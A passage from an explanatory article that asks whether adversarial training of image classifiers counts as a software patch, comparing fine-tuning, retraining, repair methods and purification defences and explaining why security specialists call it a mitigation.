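| Adapting to each input | 2 to about 4,500 times the normal time | None | Usually |

These defences take extra time on every image, whereas fine-tuning is done once. Jeddi and colleagues' ten-epoch run took 486 minutes. Yan and Ng's method, at 7.75 seconds per image, takes that long to process about 3,800 images. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system, voting over 100 copies, takes that long to process about 240,000. These comparisons are rough because the experiments used different hardware, but a busy service could receive more than either number of images within a day.

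## Does adversarial training count as patching?

Adversarial training counts as patching when it starts from a classifier already in use and the owner ships the result as an update. Training from random weights instead produces a new model for the same task. Either way, attacks within a chosen threat model succeed less often but are not ruled out, so security specialists tend to call adversarial training a mitigation.

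People who disagree about whether adversarial training counts as patching usually have different properties of a patch in mind. The table compares both kinds of adversarial training, and NNrepair, which solves for new weights in a single layer, against the five properties of a software patch.

| Property | Adversarial training from random weights | Short adversarial fine-tuning | NNrepair |
|---|---|---|---|
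| Local | No, every weight is new | No, any weight may change | Yes, one layer |
| Little work | No, about 11 times the passes of ordinary training | Yes, about half the passes | No retraining, but a hard problem for the solver |
| Targets a known fault | A whole threat model | A whole threat model | A list of misread inputs |
| Can reach existing copies | Yes, as a file of weights | Yes, as a file of weights | Yes, as a short list of changes |
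| Harmless | No | No | Nearly, on CIFAR-10 |

The drop in standard accuracy can understate the harm done by adversarial training, because it doesn't show how many images only the old model classified correctly. These are called regressions. Mądry and colleagues' larger network misclassified 4.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training and 12.7% after adversarial training. Regressions therefore made up between 7.9% of images, if the second version repeated all of the first version's mistakes, and 12.7%, if it corrected them all. An owner can count regressions by running both models on the same images. Fine-tuning should cause fewer than training from scratch, since it begins with the old model's answers, but researchers usually report only accuracy.

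### Maintaining a model or replacing it

Software engineers often treat adversarial training as something to do to a finished model. Wei and colleagues, who built the DeepPatch filter switch, describe retraining on adversarial examples as a way to maintain a model, but object that it often lowers standard accuracy. *A Post-Training Framework for Improving the Performance of Deep Learning Models*, by Jiang, Yang and colleagues, uses "post-training" for work on finished models and calls it an effective way to improve them. Rawat and colleagues call adversarial training a "post-processing step" in their title.

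The case against calling adversarial training a patch starts with its objective. A software patch changes what a program does with the inputs that trigger a bug, but adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst point of a whole region around every training image. At a budget of 8/255, each pixel value can take 17 brightness levels, so the region around one CIFAR-10 image contains about 10³⁷⁸⁰ digital images. A network can't handle that many inputs case by case, so it has to rely on different features to do well on them.

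There is good evidence that it does. In an experiment described in Davis's 2024 LessWrong essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo adversarially trained image networks with l2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10, then looked for changes of length up to 30 that would alter the networks' labels. (Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130.) The changes that fooled these networks also changed what people reported seeing when they viewed the images for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of length 30 had no effect on people. The networks therefore seem to use some of the same features as people, even for changes well beyond their training budgets.

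*Defense That Attacks* (2025) gave 36 network designs identical adversarial training and found that adversarial examples made on the hardened networks transferred to other models much better than examples made on ordinary ones. Attackers can therefore download a published hardened model and use it against other people's classifiers. Software patches carry a related risk, since attackers can study a patch to find the bug in copies that nobody has updated.

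These results show that adversarial training changes a classifier deeply, but they don't settle whether the outcome is a patch. A customer who receives new weights can't easily tell whether they came from fine-tuning or from training from scratch. The difference matters mostly to the owner, who pays for the training, and to anyone who depends on the old model's exact answers.

It is more useful to ask separately whether a method starts from the existing model and whether it targets listed attacks or a threat model. PatchPro, which repairs stored neighbourhoods around listed images, is a patch in both respects. Adversarial fine-tuning also starts from the existing model but has a much broader aim. Adversarial training from random weights is a patch in neither respect. Training from random weights with a fixed list of adversarial examples added to the data would produce a new model with a patch's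 narrow aim.

### Symptom or cause?

A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argued that adversarial training is "merely patching symptoms", for instance by making a system give less weight to certain features, but offered this only as an impression from a video about adversarial robustness. The replies mostly did not address this. One instead disputed the commenter's claim that networks rely too much on fine detail, saying that very large networks do not. The commenter asked whether size alone explained the improvement or whether designers had also been correcting for the problem.

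The cause of adversarial examples determines whether giving less weight to certain features treats a symptom. Ilyas and colleagues argue that many adversarial examples come from faint but informative patterns. To test this, they altered photographs until a network misclassified them, then trained a new network on only the altered images, with the wrong labels. For example, a photograph of a bird altered so that the first network classified it as a bicycle would be labeled "bicycle". The new network still classified ordinary photographs well, so the faint patterns must carry real information about the class.

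*Discussion and Author Responses* adds that some adversarial examples may still be bugs, but that "simply patching up the 'bugs'" will not remove the vulnerability. If this is right, the commenter has described the treatment correctly but misjudged it. The attacker exploits the network's reliance on fragile features, so reducing that reliance addresses the cause of the vulnerability.

But a feature is fragile only relative to a threat model. Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, which has one strong feature and 100 weak ones, illustrates this. Under an l-infinity limit of 0.6, the classifier that used only the strong feature was robust and the one that averaged the weak features was not. Suppose the attacker instead has an l1 limit of 1.2, which means the changes to all features can total at most 1.2. The attacker can then move the strong feature from 1 to −0.2, reversing its sign, so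 the first classifier gets every input wrong. The average of the weak features can move by only 0.012, so the second classifier keeps 99.8% accuracy.

Hardening therefore removed the cause of one weakness and created another. Adversarial training addresses the underlying problem if that problem is the classifier's reliance on features the l-infinity attacker can reverse, but training with one threat model is only a partial solution if the classifier hasn't learned what people mean by the labels. The commenter seems to have had the second problem in mind, and also pointed out that someone must specify what the attacker may do and supply correct labels for the attacked inputs.

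Davis quotes an older disagreement about whether more resources would solve the problem. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, predicted that gradient descent would keep leaving "weird squiggles" in what a network learns, and that no realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed that adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44% for Mądry and colleagues' network to about 74% in 2024, helped by a much larger network and many synthetic images. This is the kind of substantial progress Christiano expected, but the 2024 network still fails on about a quarter of the images, even though they are very small and the threat model was chosen in advance.

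### New algorithms and new kinds of change

A patch for one attack algorithm would fail when the attacker switched to another. Adversarial training mostly keeps working after such a switch. Mądry and colleagues trained their network against PGD alone, yet AutoAttack lowered its robust accuracy by only about three points. *Not So Robust After All* (2023) similarly found that networks trained against PGD were reasonably stable under some variants of PGD and of the one-step fast gradient sign method. Repairs of listed examples do much worse. After APRNN repaired a network on a set of images, AutoAttack fooled the network on those same images.

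Robustness to new kinds of change is much weaker. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a set of ImageNet attacks, four of them new, that defenders had not trained against. They concluded that existing defences gave little robustness to these attacks, and that l-infinity tests gave a narrow picture of how robust a model was.

Changing the distance measure is enough to expose the problem. The table compares a classifier trained only on l-infinity attacks with two diffusion purifiers: DiffPure, which trains on no attacks, and ADBM, which fine-tunes its diffusion model against l-infinity attacks. The purifiers' results come from *AMRM-Pure* (2026), and the classifier's come from Croce and Hein's measurements. All figures are robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

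| Defence | l1 limit of 12 | l2 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained classifier | 7.7 | 59.8 (limit of 0.5) |
| DiffPure | 44.3 | 60.8 (limit of 1) |
| ADBM | 49.6 | 63.3 (limit of 1) |

The classifier's protection carried over well to l2 changes but hardly at all to l1 changes. The purifiers' robustness did not collapse under l1 attacks. Their figures may be too high, since earlier tests of DiffPure overstated its robustness by more than 20 points, but an error of that size would still leave DiffPure well above 7.7%. If so, the weakness under l1 attacks comes from how the classifier was trained, not from the images.

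*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews training on several kinds of attack at once, new training objectives, larger networks and ensembles, and concludes that all of them bring limited gains. The new objectives improve only marginally on plain adversarial training, and the larger networks and ensembles need too much computation to be practical.

Real attackers may not keep to these mathematical limits. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing websites. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. The taxonomy also reports more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity checks of ID.me, a face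 recognition service, in the second half of 2020, some of them by people wearing masks. None of these changes fits inside an l-infinity ball of 8/255, so a classifier hardened at that budget offers no assurance against them.

### Patching again when a new attack appears

If nobody can foresee every attack, an owner can update the model as attacks appear. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, set out a procedure that closely resembles the way companies patch software:

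1. The owner trains a model adversarially against the known attacks for 100 epochs and releases it.
2. Researchers publish a new attack, such as one that shifts parts of an image slightly instead of changing their brightness.
3. The owner fine-tunes the released model for 10 epochs and releases the new version within a set grace period.
4. The process repeats with the next attack.

The owner accepts a higher loss during the grace period than after it. The first release should therefore offer some protection against attacks nobody has thought of yet, and each update should preserve the protection from earlier ones. Ordinary adversarial training does poorly at both. For example, fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 network on a spatial attack alone reduced its robustness to the l2 attacks it had trained on first. The owner may therefore have to train on old attacks again in every update. Software patches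 can conflict too, but fixing one bug doesn't normally bring back the previous one.

Dai and colleagues start from a bound on how differently a model h can perform under two attacks. With high probability, the gap between the two average losses is at most

M · (average of d₁(x) + d₂(x)) + D

where d₁(x) and d₂(x) are the furthest that each attack can move the model's logits from their values on the unaltered image x. M depends on how sharply the loss responds to the logits, and D shrinks as the number of images grows. They therefore add a penalty to the training loss:

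adversarial loss + λ · average over x of [ the maximum over x′ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ]

This resembles TRADES but measures the ordinary distance between logits instead of the difference between predicted probabilities. Approximating the maximum with a single attack step keeps the extra computation low.

The bound motivates the penalty but does not guarantee that it works. The penalty reduces how far a known attack can move the logits, but the bound also depends on how far the unknown attack can move them. A small gap does not prove robustness either, since a model that gave every image the same logits would have no gap. The experiments are more persuasive. On a sequence of l2, spatial and colour-changing attacks, the penalty raised the share of images that the model classified correctly under every attack by 5.48 percentage points. Across more than 100 combinations of attacks, its benefit during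 fine-tuning reached 7.85 points. Using randomly altered images in the penalty instead of attacked ones took less computation and helped the first release, but was not enough to preserve robustness during fine-tuning.

This is the closest adversarial training comes to routine patching. The penalty makes each update less damaging, but the owner still has to wait for someone to discover an attack before training against it.

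### Why security specialists prefer "mitigation"

In *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) warn that patches for machine-learning systems often fix a vulnerability only partly. Their example is the winning entry in a competition to make image classifiers resist subtle noise. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and the additional training used over a billion images, but the same types of alteration still fooled the classifier more than half the time.

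The accuracy loss in that example is larger than usual. Robust ImageNet models in *VanillaBench* were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design, although the competition may have allowed larger changes. But the incomplete protection is typical. Before the edit, the ImageNet network that Amini and colleagues modified with MeanSparse failed on about 40% of photographs under AutoAttack at 4/255.

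Lohn and Hoffman give further reasons why vendors may leave a known weakness in place. Retraining can be too expensive. OpenAI noticed a bug affecting its language model GPT-3 but decided that it was not worth retraining the model at an estimated cost of $4.6 million. Protection against one attack can also increase vulnerability to another, as in the artificial task above. Their example is a defence that makes it harder to hide a tank from a classifier but easier to make the classifier detect a tank that isn't there.

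They also point out that distribution can be difficult, although it looks like the easiest of the five properties to satisfy. When each customer has fine-tuned their own copy of a model, sending everyone the same new weights would erase those adjustments, and the vendor can't verify that every copy is secure. A face recognition system that adapts to its owner may even have weaknesses that no other copy shares.

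They therefore advise people who disclose these weaknesses to emphasise mitigations over patches, such as preprocessing the inputs and adding independent or redundant sensors, and to inform users as well as vendors. Repairs can be difficult in other areas of computing too. The fixes for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, came slowly, they note, and made computers slower. A repair with drawbacks can still be a patch, so adversarial training's failure to remove the weakness is a stronger argument against calling it a patch than the accuracy it loses.

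Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, reached similar conclusions after a workshop of security, legal and government specialists. They expect more mitigation and less outright removal of vulnerabilities. They also note that what counts as a vulnerability is often unclear, since someone who wears sunglasses in front of a face recognition camera may not be attacking anything. Their agreement with the earlier work is not fully independent, because Lohn co-wrote both policy papers and Spring, whose own work separates fixes from mitigations, co-wrote the workshop report.

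The terms used in vulnerability databases help explain why "patch" fits badly. In *Position*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues distinguish a weakness, which is a type of fault, from a vulnerability, which is a weakness in a particular system that someone could exploit. Software companies usually patch vulnerabilities one at a time. Bieringer and colleagues argue that the known problems with AI systems are mostly independent of the model, so the same kind of attack may work on any classifier. Hardening one classifier therefore addresses only one instance of the weakness, and only in part.

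NIST's 2025 taxonomy is more favourable to adversarial training than Lohn and Hoffman were, though it agrees with them about the drawbacks. After describing how researchers broke many other defences, Vassilev and colleagues list three classes that have "proven to be resilient": adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. They still classify all three as mitigations, and say that building models that resist adversarial attacks without losing accuracy is an open problem. They also say that a mitigation's effectiveness depends on how well it withstands unforeseen attacks, which is where adversarial training is weakest.

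They describe adversarial training as a way to train a model, with new adversarial examples generated throughout the run. They describe randomised smoothing as a method that "transforms any classifier" into one with provable robustness. Smoothing is closer to a software patch because it leaves the original weights alone and the owner can switch it off.
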